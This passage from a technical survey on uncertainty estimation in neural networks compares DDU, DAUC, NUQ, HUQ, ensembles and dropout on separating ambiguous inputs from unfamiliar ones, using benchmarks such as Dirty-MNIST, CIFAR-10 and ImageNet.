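Mukhoti and colleagues made ambiguous digits with a generative network that encodes an image as a short list of numbers and decodes such a list back into an image. They mixed the lists of two real digits, such as a 4 and a 9, and decoded the result. An ensemble of digit classifiers then supplied the labels. If it gave 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 9, the image received several labels drawn at random with those probabilities.

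Some of the mixtures didn't look like any digit, so the team discarded images on which the ensemble's mutual information was high. This left 60,000 ambiguous training images, which they combined with MNIST's 60,000 ordinary ones.

The true ambiguity of each image is therefore known only as accurately as the ensemble estimated it. The filter may also favour mutual information in later comparisons, because it kept the ambiguous images on which the networks agreed about the class probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the labelling ensemble and trained new networks for their experiments, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

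*Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the DDU paper, tested how well softmax entropy and density each detect both ambiguity and novelty. The tests used a ResNet-18, a common residual network, trained on Dirty-MNIST. Softmax entropy separated clean digits from ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC was 0.84 for separating digits of either kind from Fashion-MNIST clothing, because clothing and ambiguous digits often had similar entropies. Density reached 0.998 on that second task but was little use for finding ambiguity, because clean and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities.

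### Choosing which images to label

The goal of active learning is to train a good model with few labels. The model first trains on a small labelled set. The most useful examples in an unlabelled pool are then selected using a score, someone labels them, and the model trains again on the larger set.

Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 clean digits and added five labelled images per round until they had 300. The pool held 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. With random selection, only about four of the first 220 images added would have been clean. They measured accuracy on ordinary MNIST test digits.

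Choosing points to label by DDU's density brought the network to 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while choosing by softmax entropy never got it above 50%. DUQ, SNGP and the predictive entropy of a three-network ensemble also did much worse than DDU and the same ensemble's mutual information, as did the feature density of VGG-16, a network without residual connections.

In the 2021 version, the test started with 50 labels. DDU reached 85% with 265 labels, while softmax entropy peaked at 58%. Ambiguous images made up a much larger share of the images selected by softmax entropy and ensemble entropy than of those selected by density or mutual information, and the difference grew as the training set grew.

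With only clean digits in the pool, the methods were much closer:

| Score used to choose labels | Labels needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ensemble mutual information | 155 |
| DDU density | 160 |
| Ensemble predictive entropy | 185 |
| Softmax entropy | 245 |

Using entropy to choose which points to label nearly stopped the model from learning on the dirty pool. A researcher who tested only on clean data could conclude that the method just wastes some labels.

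It is somewhat unclear what DDU's density measured in these tests. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and 240 labels over ten classes give about 24 examples per class. A covariance matrix estimated from so few examples shows no variation in most directions, so the density is undefined unless the software adds a little variance in those directions. Any input that differs from the examples in one of them then gets an extremely low density.

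The team's own measurements show this. With 1% of Dirty-MNIST (about 120 images per class), the average log density of test images was about −270 trillion, compared with −1,279 with 10% (about 1,200 per class). So in the active-learning test, DDU's score was probably closer to an input's distance from the few labelled examples than to the density of a well-fitted normal distribution. The test still supports using the features to choose which images to label, but it is weaker evidence for the Gaussian model.

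The pool also favored DDU because it contained only digits and mixtures of digits. A real pool might include blank scans and unrelated photographs, and a rule that picks the strangest images first would select those for labeling too.

### Abstaining from a decision and buying data

Abstention depends on the chance that a model's prediction is wrong, whatever the reason, so a model may be right to abstain on an ambiguous input. The same input can still be a poor choice for labeling, which depends on how much the model would learn from the label.

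The earlier Gaussian process calculation gives values for the second quantity. Mutual information was 0.005 nats for the input in the overlap and 0.094 nats for the one far from all the data. Mutual information is how much one more label is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty about its own class scores. A label for the faraway input is therefore expected to reduce that uncertainty about 19 times as much, though the two inputs rank equally by entropy.

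Suppose a model can abstain by referring a case to a person, with a loss of 1 for each referral and 10 for each wrong decision. It should refer any case with more than a 10% chance of error. With classes centred at −1 and 1, this covers every familiar input between about −1.1 and 1.1. More training data would not help with these inputs, but referral still can if the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, such as another feature of the case. If the reviewer sees only x, they too can only guess when the classes are equally likely, and the referral is wasted.

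| x | DDU's result | Abstain? | Buy a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Familiar, ambiguous | Yes, if a reviewer knows more | No |
| 2 | Familiar, clear | No | No |
| 6 | Unfamiliar | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns differ at x = 0, so no single ranking of the inputs can serve both purposes. A method that ignores ambiguous points will miss many of a fraud detector's errors, but ignoring them makes it good at choosing which transactions to investigate for new training labels. DUQ has only one score, an input's similarity to the nearest class centroid. This score tends to be low for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, which probably explains DUQ's poor result on the dirty pool. Hofman and colleagues' software library also has two scores for DDU and one for DUQ.

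### Softmax entropy on unfamiliar inputs

DDU also did well at detecting unfamiliar photographs. These are the AUROC values for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN, averaged over 25 runs with a wide residual network:

| Method | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DDU | Density | 0.979 |
| Ensemble of five networks | Predictive entropy | 0.977 |
| Ensemble of five networks | Mutual information | 0.972 |
| Single softmax network | Softmax entropy | 0.944 |
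| SNGP | Predictive entropy | 0.940 |
| DUQ | Kernel distance | 0.937 |

The gap between DDU and the ensemble's entropy is smaller than the error on either figure. More surprisingly, the ensemble's entropy did no worse than its mutual information, although entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 having few ambiguous photographs, so that nearly all the high entropies come from unfamiliar inputs. Benchmarks with so few ambiguous inputs can't show whether a method confuses ambiguity with novelty.

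The single network's 0.944 is respectable, but Mukhoti and colleagues give a reason not to rely on it. Suppose an ensemble has the same predictive entropy for an ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one, and correctly gives the unfamiliar one higher mutual information. Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and the average of the members' own entropies, so that average must be lower for the unfamiliar input. At least one member is therefore more confident about the unfamiliar input than about the ambiguous one. Each member is an ordinary softmax network, so someone who had trained only that one would rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

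The earlier ensemble example is an extreme case. Every member was more confident about the input where their predictions split between 95% and 5% than about the input where they all predicted 50%.

In the 2021 version, Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that softmax entropy cannot capture epistemic uncertainty. In the main text of the published version they softened this to "might not", which is all the proof supports, but they kept the stronger wording in the appendix. The proof concerns pairs of inputs with similar predictive entropy and doesn't show how common the reversals are. But they found that 30 networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave considerably different entropy distributions on SVHN, so the quality of the score depends partly on which network is used.

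Tests on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs, show how the two scores vary across an image when the network classifies every pixel. Softmax entropy was high along the edges of objects, where it is often unclear which object a pixel belongs to. In one photograph, the network misclassified a large patch. The density was low across the whole patch, while the entropy was high only along its edges. DDU took 264 milliseconds per pass, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three.

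### Why DDU keeps the softmax

A mixture with one normal distribution per class already gives class probabilities through Bayes' rule, so the softmax might seem redundant. Mukhoti and colleagues keep both because the best mixture for one job may not be the best for the other. The fit maximises the joint log-likelihood of labels and features, which splits into two parts:

log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z).

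Good class probabilities need the first term on the right to be high, and a good density needs the second to be high. A fit that maximises their sum can leave both terms lower than they could be.

Overlap alone doesn't cause this conflict. In the example with classes centred at −1 and 1, each class is normally distributed, so the fitted mixture gets both the density and the class probabilities right. But mislabelled examples are enough to cause it. Suppose the classes are centred at −3 and 3 and 4% of the labels are swapped at random. The swapped examples lie far from the rest of their labelled class, so they increase its fitted standard deviation from 1 to 1.54.

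| Quantity | True value | Fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a class 2 label at x = 3 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| Density at x = 3 | 0.199 | 0.128 |
| Density at x = 0 | 0.004 | 0.052 |

The mixture's class probabilities are overconfident, and its density is much too high in the nearly empty middle. Fitting two normal distributions without the labels would recover the true density. But if each distribution then represented one class, the probability of class 2 at x = 3 would be practically 1. A logistic curve trained on the labels correctly gives about 0.96 there.

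The effect is smaller on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified almost as accurately as the softmax (95.9% against 96.0%), but its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was higher (4.1% against 2.2%).

Keeping the softmax corrects the class probabilities but not the density, because DDU still uses the labels to fit its normal distributions. In the example, the fitted density at the midpoint is about 40% of its value at the class centres, when it should be about 2%. DDU could mistake an unfamiliar input there for a familiar one. Noisy labels can therefore weaken its novelty score as well, even though the score does not use labels at prediction time.

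### Replications and criticisms

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* repeated the Dirty-MNIST comparison in 2025 and reproduced the main finding that density separates digits from clothing, while entropy separates clean digits from ambiguous ones. The results were less favourable to spectral normalisation.

| Network | Density: digits vs clothing | Entropy: clean vs ambiguous |
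|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

For the residual network, normalisation didn't improve the density score in this test, and the entropy score was much worse with it. Features from the earlier layer still vary within each class but already separate the classes well, and using them let even VGG-16 detect clothing almost perfectly without retraining. However, digits are easy to tell from clothing, and a score of 0.99 leaves little room for normalisation to help.

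A 2026 particle physics paper, *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, gave a less favorable assessment of DDU. It used simulations of the Large Hadron Collider to predict whether a particle would stay in the machine or be lost. The boundary between the two outcomes is chaotic, so uncertainty should be high there. Of the three methods tested, DDU had the highest accuracy (97.0%) and the lowest calibration error. But its uncertainty was high inside the stable region in two of the three machine configurations mapped, and inside the unstable region in the third. The team trained each method only once.

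Part of this criticism seems misdirected. The team treats DDU's density as its measure of uncertainty, but density should not be low at a boundary with plenty of training data. DDU uses softmax entropy to measure ambiguity there, and the good calibration suggests that entropy would have identified the boundary.

High uncertainty in the middle of a well-sampled class is harder to justify. One possible cause is that raw densities aren't comparable between classes. The last block of the team's DDU network had four units. If one class's features are twice as spread out as another's in all four dimensions, its density is 16 times lower even at its centre, so typical members of the more varied class would look unfamiliar.

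In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation*, Shojaei Miandashti, Zou and Mehltretter (2024) found the same pattern in laser scans of streets. DDU's predictions were confident for the road but uncertain for the terrain beside it, though the training data contained plenty of both. They object that density values vary too much between datasets and feature spaces to be a consistent measure, and that softmax outputs are often overconfident.

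They address the first problem sensibly, by measuring an input's distance from each class in units of that class's own spread and flagging the input if it lies beyond the range that should contain 97.5% of the class. This method caught 97.6% of the points from a category left out of training and wrongly flagged 3.4% of familiar points, close to the theoretical 2.5%.

Their replacement for epistemic uncertainty is less convincing. They draw many mixtures whose class means and covariances vary within estimation error, and measure how often the predicted class changes. In the example with classes centred at −1 and 1, about half of these mixtures would assign x = 0 to class 1 and half to class 2, however much training data there was, so the score would be at its maximum for an input that more data cannot resolve. At x = 6 nearly all the mixtures would agree on class 2, so the score would be close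 to 0, and only the separate distance test would flag the input. They also take ambiguity from the mixture's class probabilities, which reintroduces the conflict that led Mukhoti and colleagues to keep the softmax.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) argues that success at OOD detection doesn't show that a method measures epistemic uncertainty correctly, though it accepts OOD detection as a fair test of methods meant for that purpose. The paper's definition of epistemic uncertainty includes errors that a model makes because it is too simple or badly trained. DDU's density contains no information about such errors, since it depends only on where the features lie. If a network put the class boundary in the wrong place, in a region with plenty of data, it could give wrong answers with high density and low entropy, and DDU would report those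 inputs as familiar and unambiguous.

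## Methods that sort or combine the two kinds of uncertainty

DDU scores novelty and ambiguity separately, and neither score reflects where the network tends to make mistakes. Rejecting the least reliable 10% of predictions also requires a single ranking rather than two. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 address these problems. DAUC sorts uncertain inputs by cause, NUQ adds an ambiguity score to a score for sparse data, and HUQ combines two rankings into one.

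### DAUC: sorting inputs by cause

Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) introduced DAUC, a density-based approach for uncertainty categorization, in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* DAUC takes inputs that another method has flagged as uncertain and looks for the reason. It measures how closely an input x resembles a set D of labelled examples by a density in feature space:

density(x given D) = average over all x′ in D of k(f(x), f(x′)),

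where f(x) is the feature vector and k is a Gaussian kernel. DAUC computes this density for three kinds of set:

| Category | Set D | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | The training set | Density below that of every training example |
| Boundary | Validation examples of other classes that the network got right | Density above a threshold |
| Frequent error | Validation examples that the network wrongly put in the class it now predicts | Density above a threshold |

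With more than two classes, the boundary score and the frequent-error score are each a sum of densities, one for each of the other classes. An input can belong to both the boundary and frequent-error categories.

The thresholds depend on the network's accuracy on validation data. If it gets 20% of those examples wrong, each threshold is the score that the top 20% of inputs exceed. The validation set has to be separate from the training set, because a flexible network makes few mistakes on examples it was trained on. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues compute the thresholds from the scores of the test inputs, which requires a batch of these inputs but not their labels. The remaining setting is the kernel's width, or bandwidth, which they fix at 1 after rescaling the features.

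The frequent-error category covers regions with plenty of data where the network is confidently wrong, which DDU misses. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear classifier on the two-moons dataset. They added two small clusters on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary, and DAUC put them in the frequent-error category but not in the boundary category. Their points aren't ambiguous, and a more flexible classifier could get them right.

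The main test used Dirty-MNIST, with the ambiguous digits as the boundary cases and Fashion-MNIST clothing as the outliers. Sun and colleagues also built Dirty-CIFAR-10 by blending photographs in a similar way, and used handwritten digits as its outliers. Precision is the share of inputs flagged as a category that belong to it, and recall is the share of inputs in that category that DAUC flags.

| Category | Dirty-MNIST: precision | Dirty-MNIST: recall | Dirty-CIFAR-10: precision | Dirty-CIFAR-10: recall |
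|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| Boundary | 0.959 | 0.963 | 0.813 | 0.975 |
| Frequent error | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.688 | 0.724 |

The boundary results are good evidence that features can reveal ambiguity. The outliers were easy to recognise in both tests. The frequent-error figures for Dirty-MNIST are less impressive than they look, because half of the test examples in that comparison were errors. DAUC flagged about 8% of the correct predictions. At the same threshold, precision would be about 0.37 if only 5% of all predictions were wrong.

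The boundary category also mixes inherently ambiguous inputs with inputs near a boundary that better training could move. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the model may improve predictions on boundary cases, and for some inputs it probably would. On three tabular datasets, they retrained a linear model on only the training examples most similar to the inputs in both the boundary and frequent-error categories, and it became more accurate on those inputs. But fine-tuning would not help at x = 0 in the example with classes centred at −1 and 1.

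DAUC can't identify examples with contrary labels, and such labels can distort its results. In the earlier example with classes centred at −3 and 3 and 4% of the labels swapped, nearly all the validation errors are typical examples with the wrong label, so they are densest at the class centres. The frequent-error score is therefore highest there, although predictions at the centres are as reliable as any. This happens because the score measures how concentrated errors are around a point, without dividing by how many correct predictions are there. DAUC partly avoids the problem by sorting only inputs that another method has already flagged.

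Sun and colleagues applied DAUC to ensembles, MC dropout and Bayesian networks, but not to DUQ or DUE. On Dirty-MNIST, the 5% of inputs with the highest uncertainty under the ensemble were almost all outliers, while some outliers were among the inputs with the lowest uncertainty under MC dropout.

### NUQ: adding ambiguity to sparse data

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) proposed NUQ in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*. It works on the features of a network that is already trained. To estimate the probability of class 2 at an input, it takes a weighted vote of the training examples nearby:

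η(x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ)·yᵢ / Σ k(x − xᵢ),

where x now stands for a feature vector, yᵢ is 1 for class 2 and 0 for class 1, and k gives nearer examples more weight. The total uncertainty is

U(x) = min(η, 1 − η) + 2·√(2/π)·τ, with τ² = (C/N)·η(1 − η)/p(x).

The first term is the chance that the more likely class is wrong, which measures ambiguity. The second term estimates the extra error expected because η is only an estimate. It grows as the density p(x) falls and shrinks as the number of training examples, N, rises. C is a constant that depends on the kernel and its bandwidth.

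In the example with classes centred at −1 and 1, suppose x is the only feature, there are 10,000 training examples and the bandwidth is 0.1. With the true values of η and p, the formula gives:

| x | Ambiguity term | Sparse-data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.527 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.000006 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The total is higher at both the tied input and the faraway input than at x = 2, which is not true of either entropy or density alone. But the sparse-data term is only about 2.8 times larger at x = 6 than at x = 0, although the density is more than 300,000 times lower. The factor η(1 − η) cancels most of the difference, because the vote at x = 6 is nearly unanimous and so has little sampling noise. At x = 5 the sparse-data term is lower than at the tie. With a million examples and the same bandwidth, the total at x = 6 falls to 0.008, below the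 0.019 at x = 2, even though the training set would still probably contain nothing as far out as 6.

The example also makes NUQ look better than it would in practice, because a real model has to estimate η. At x = 6 the nearest training examples would almost certainly all belong to class 2. The estimate of η would then be 1, both terms would be 0, and NUQ as published would show no uncertainty. Kotelevskii and colleagues got good results on unfamiliar images, so this failure may be rare when there are many classes and an unfamiliar image's neighbours have several different labels. It is still a risk in two-class problems such as fraud detection.

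The image tests of NUQ used only its sparse-data term. When NUQ estimated p(x) with one normal distribution per class, as DDU does, it performed about the same as DDU. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, NUQ distinguished CIFAR-100 images from SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.896 for DDU. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, NUQ estimated p(x) with a kernel instead and reached 0.995 and 0.824 on two sets of unusual images, compared with 0.801 and 0.741 for DDU. The NUQ paper suggests that a single normal distribution fits the more irregular ImageNet classes poorly.

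There is less evidence on ambiguity. One test used 5,000 points drawn from three overlapping normal distributions on a line, with no network involved, and the ambiguity term was high where the true probabilities were near 50%. In a two-moons illustration with only 200 training points, NUQ's total uncertainty was high in the area between the classes, but DDU's density didn't mark that area as uncertain. The comparison is unfair to DDU, which uses softmax entropy, not density, to measure ambiguity.

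In the most practical test, a model trained on a small part of the data had to reject its least reliable predictions on short texts. NUQ matched or beat the highest softmax probability. On a grammar task, DDU's density did much worse with 1% of the training data, but the methods performed more similarly as the data grew. Kotelevskii and colleagues also prove that a rejection rule based on NUQ approaches the best possible rule as the training set grows, wherever the density is above zero. At x = 6, getting close to the best rule would take many millions of examples.

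NUQ needs little tuning. Cross-validation on the training data picks the bandwidth that classifies best, so setting it requires no unfamiliar inputs, and any number of neighbours above about 20 gives similar results. The choice between the two density estimates is less rigorous because it depended on how well each detected the unfamiliar test images.

Contrary labels affect the ambiguity term as they should, but they can't be detected individually. A network that has memorised a wrong label may also have moved that example's features among those of the wrong class, so the label no longer looks odd, even to someone checking the training set for errors.

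### HUQ: choosing or averaging ranks

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) designed HUQ for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where people often disagree about the right label. Their paper, *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, starts from two scores for each text. One measures novelty, for example DDU's density, and the other is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. The two have different scales, so HUQ converts each to a rank, with higher ranks for more uncertain texts. It then applies one of three rules:

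| Text | HUQ's score |
|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | Ambiguity rank among the familiar texts only |
| Familiar and ambiguous | Ambiguity rank among all texts |
| Less familiar | (1 − α) × novelty rank + α × ambiguity rank, both among all texts |

A text is familiar if its novelty score is below one threshold, and ambiguous if its softmax score is above another. If 200 of 1,000 texts are familiar, a familiar text that is not ambiguous scores at most 200, while a familiar text among the 5% most ambiguous scores above 950.

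DDU ignores entropy when the density is low, but HUQ still uses it. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that networks often generalise somewhat beyond their training data, so the softmax still contains some information there.

Averaging ranks can erase the differences between inputs. In the example on a line, with classes at −1 and 1, novelty and ambiguity rank all inputs in opposite orders. Among 1,000 inputs, the two ranks always add up to 1,001, so with α = 0.5 every less familiar input gets the same score, 500.5. The rules for familiar inputs can make the scores worse. If the densest 20% count as familiar and the top 10% as ambiguous, inputs between about 0.21 and 0.41 from the tie get the lowest scores of all, though predictions there are wrong 31% to 40% of the time. Tuning should avoid both problems by setting α to 1 and treating no input as familiar, which reduces HUQ to the softmax score.

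Vazhentsev and colleagues tune α and both thresholds separately for each trained model, using a labelled 20% of the training set. They choose the values that give the best abstention results, meaning the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve. This area adds up the errors as the model answers more and more texts, starting with the most certain. The final comparison uses the same metric. Because HUQ can nearly reproduce either of the two uncertainty measures it combines, it should seldom do much worse than either.

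With a language model called ELECTRA and DDU's density as the novelty score, HUQ beat both ingredients on all eight datasets. These are six of them:

| Dataset | Softmax | DDU density | HUQ | Reduction from the better ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) | 71.0 | 76.3 | 63.9 | 10.0% |
| 20 News Groups (topics) | 433 | 398 | 371 | 6.7% |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 446 | 448 | 429 | 3.8% |
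| Twitter (offensive language) | 887 | 915 | 870 | 1.9% |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 112 | 171 | 110 | 1.8% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 3,529 | 4,711 | 3,514 | 0.4% |

On five of the eight datasets, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation across training runs. With BERT, another language model, HUQ did better than both of the uncertainty measures it combines on five datasets.

The Twitter result is the most relevant to overlap regions, because Vazhentsev and colleagues built that test set from texts on which annotators disagreed. Density alone did worse than the softmax there, as expected if the errors come from ambiguity, and combining the two helped only slightly. With BERT, HUQ did slightly worse than the softmax on the same texts (903 against 897).

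HUQ gained least where the test texts differed most from the training texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that errors there come mainly from unfamiliar inputs, which the novelty score already handles. Their results don't fit this explanation well, because DDU's density did worse than the softmax on the three datasets with the largest differences, including Jigsaw and Amazon. A simpler explanation for those datasets is that the density had little to add.

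The averaging seems to matter more than the choice of rule. Changing α affected the results more than changing either threshold. In the tuned examples that Vazhentsev and colleagues plot for another novelty score, the threshold for "familiar" was zero on three of the eight datasets, so HUQ used only the weighted average on those three.

HUQ does not help with contrary labels, because a mislabelled text that looks typical ranks low on both uncertainty scores. Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that mislabelled data can show low uncertainty.

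### Newer tests and language models

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) studied abstention on medical texts, with tasks such as predicting a patient's death or assigning diagnosis codes. They didn't select the inputs for ambiguity.

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, compared HUQ with other uncertainty scores on the task of classifying sentences as simple or complex. They found that the softmax was strong on texts like the training data, while MC dropout was more consistent across languages and sources. The texts were graded on a six-level scale of language difficulty, and the study treated the lowest three levels as "simple" and the highest two as "complex". Leaving out the fourth level probably removed many of the most ambiguous sentences.

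*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) provides a more direct test, using language models and questions with more than one valid answer. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can be answered with 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. Semantic entropy, a common uncertainty score, is the entropy over several sampled answers grouped by meaning. It would be high for this question even if every sampled answer were valid.

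In fraud detection, each transaction has one recorded label, so a prediction on a tied case is wrong half the time. In this test, an answer counts as right if it matches any valid reading, so answers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that error rates rose with semantic entropy on clear questions but changed little with it on ambiguous ones. They also cite a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues, in which the performance of uncertainty scores based on consistency or ensembles fell to near chance on ambiguous questions.

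Their remedy is to train one small network to predict whether a question is ambiguous and two others to predict errors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. The final error score averages the two error predictions, weighted by the predicted probability of ambiguity. They measured how well each score chose answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. With Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, the results were:

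| Questions | Uncertainty score | Score alone | With true ambiguity labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (often ambiguous) | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA | All six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA (mostly clear) | Mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA | All six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the true labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but that can hardly explain the third row, where the true labels didn't help at all and the predictions nearly tripled the result. It seems more likely that the ambiguity predictor passed on information from the other uncertainty scores. When the error predictor already had all six scores, the gain was 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA.

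The approach also needs training questions labeled for ambiguity, and its settings for both datasets were chosen on the same questions used for the reported results. Knowing that a question is ambiguous seems to help, but less than the largest gains suggest. The true labels raised semantic entropy's result on AmbigQA by 0.05.

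## Deterministic methods compared with dropout and ensembles

Most of the results so far come from teams testing their own method. Several other studies ran deterministic methods, dropout and ensembles on the same data, but their rankings differ, partly because they measured different things: whether a score can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs or mistakes, or whether it matches people's disagreement about the labels. They also took different scores from the same kinds of model.

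Ensembles are the usual baseline. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but add that their advantage shrinks once each member's probabilities are well calibrated.

### Finding errors in distorted images

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether a model's uncertainty rises as its accuracy falls. They rotated MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing in steps of 20 degrees, up to 180, and added increasing amounts of noise to CIFAR-10 and SVHN photographs. This test measures error detection, so novel inputs affect the result only through the mistakes they cause, and ambiguity is not scored separately.

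Their measure is the relative area under the lift curve, or rAULC. Sort the predictions from most to least certain, and let F(q) be the accuracy among the most certain fraction q. In a random order, F(q) would equal the overall accuracy a at every q. The area under the lift curve is

AULC = (average of F(q)/a over all q) − 1.

A random order therefore scores 0. The rAULC divides this number by the AULC of a perfect order, in which every right prediction comes before every wrong one. A perfect score is 100 on the scale Postels and colleagues use. A negative score means that the model tends to be more certain about its wrong predictions than its right ones.

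In the example with classes centred at −1 and 1, the best classifier has an accuracy of 0.841, and a perfect ranking has an AULC of −ln 0.841, or 0.173. Ranking by entropy gives an AULC of 0.125 and an rAULC of about 72. Ranking by low density gives an rAULC of about −94. This is the same reversal as in the AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.20.

Postels and colleagues describe rAULC as a measure of calibration, but it depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged.

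| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 54.1 | 7.1 | 43.4 | 84.2 |
| Dropout | 59.2 | 48.4 | 65.5 | 82.2 |
| Ensemble | 59.4 | 24.3 | 60.6 | 84.7 |
| DUE | 59.0 | 24.5 | 59.6 | 81.6 |
| DUQ | 61.4 | 41.8 | 37.2 | 79.2 |

DUE, scored by entropy, performs about as well as the ensemble on every dataset. Dropout is clearly best on the clothing images and also leads on CIFAR-10. DUQ does well on the two simpler datasets, where it used a small network, but comes last on CIFAR-10. It classified only 77.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against at least 84.5% for the other methods in the table, and Postels and colleagues found its training unstable. Its low rAULC there may therefore reflect poor training more than a flaw in distance scores.

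DDU scored only 38.3 on MNIST when evaluated by its density, below the ordinary softmax network. This is unsurprising because DDU's own procedure would use softmax entropy for familiar inputs.

Rotation also creates errors that no score could be expected to find. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, but its label is still 6. A network that confidently classifies it as a 9 is counted as wrong, much as it would be on any image whose label contradicts its appearance.

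The strength of the regularisation (the gradient penalty or spectral normalisation meant to prevent feature collapse) also complicates the comparison. Postels and colleagues chose it for each method by validation loss. Accuracy tends to fall as DUQ's penalty grows, so validation loss may favour weak penalties. If it did, DUQ had less protection from feature collapse in this comparison than its designers intended. But a strong constraint ties distances between features to distances between pixels, and Postels and colleagues warn that this may make the model overly sensitive to irrelevant changes if pixel distance is not very meaningful.

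They then extended the most promising methods to semantic segmentation, in which a network classifies every pixel of an image. They compared these methods only with dropout, because an ensemble of large networks takes too much memory. Under realistic changes in the images, the deterministic methods' uncertainty tracked accuracy considerably less well than dropout's. The deterministic methods still detected OOD images well, so the same score can be useful for rejecting foreign inputs but poor at predicting mistakes.

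### Novelty, error and ambiguity on the same photographs

Mucsányi and colleagues tested all three abilities. They reimplemented nineteen methods and ran them on thirteen tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They did not include DUE, and they ran DUQ only on CIFAR-10.

The novelty test mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrupted copies and measured the AUROC for telling them apart. The corruption was strong enough to cut accuracy by 27%. DDU came last, at 0.675. The best method was Mahalanobis, a relative of DDU that measures an input's distance from each class mean in several layers of the network. But its developers' procedure includes training on examples of the unfamiliar data, and here those examples had the same corruptions as the test. Ensembles did better than Mahalanobis when the corruption was one level stronger,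 and at the two strongest levels Mahalanobis did worse than an ordinary softmax network.

The number of classes may explain DDU's poor result. The ResNet-50 network has 2,048 features, but ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class, so each class's covariance matrix has zero variance in hundreds of directions, as happened when DDU chose labels for Dirty-MNIST. The Mahalanobis method uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so it can estimate that matrix from the whole training set.

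Most methods detected errors about as well as the ordinary softmax network, with an AUROC within 0.014 of its score. Two evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, did considerably better. However, they classified less accurately, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy. When the models could abstain, nearly every method did about equally well, and only a few beat the softmax network. These results make the missing softmax baseline in the Bitcoin and Ethereum experiments a more serious omission.

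Measuring ambiguity requires several labels per image, which relabelled versions of both datasets provide. Mucsányi and colleagues computed the entropy of the annotators' votes for each image, then the rank correlation between this entropy and each method's score. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost every method, whether it used one network or several. It was close to 0 for Mahalanobis, which is desirable for a score meant to measure only novelty. The comparison used DDU's best-performing score instead of its density.

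On CIFAR-10, the network that best matched the annotators on average had an extra output trained to predict whether its answer was right. This is a sensible way to find ambiguity in familiar data, because ambiguous images cause many of the mistakes there.

Method rankings on CIFAR-10 were a poor guide to rankings on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.37 for novelty and 0.08 for ambiguity. Most of the evidence in favour of DUQ and DUE comes from CIFAR-10 or simpler images, so it may not carry over to larger problems. On ImageNet, error detection barely worsened while corruption pushed accuracy below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it deteriorated along with accuracy.

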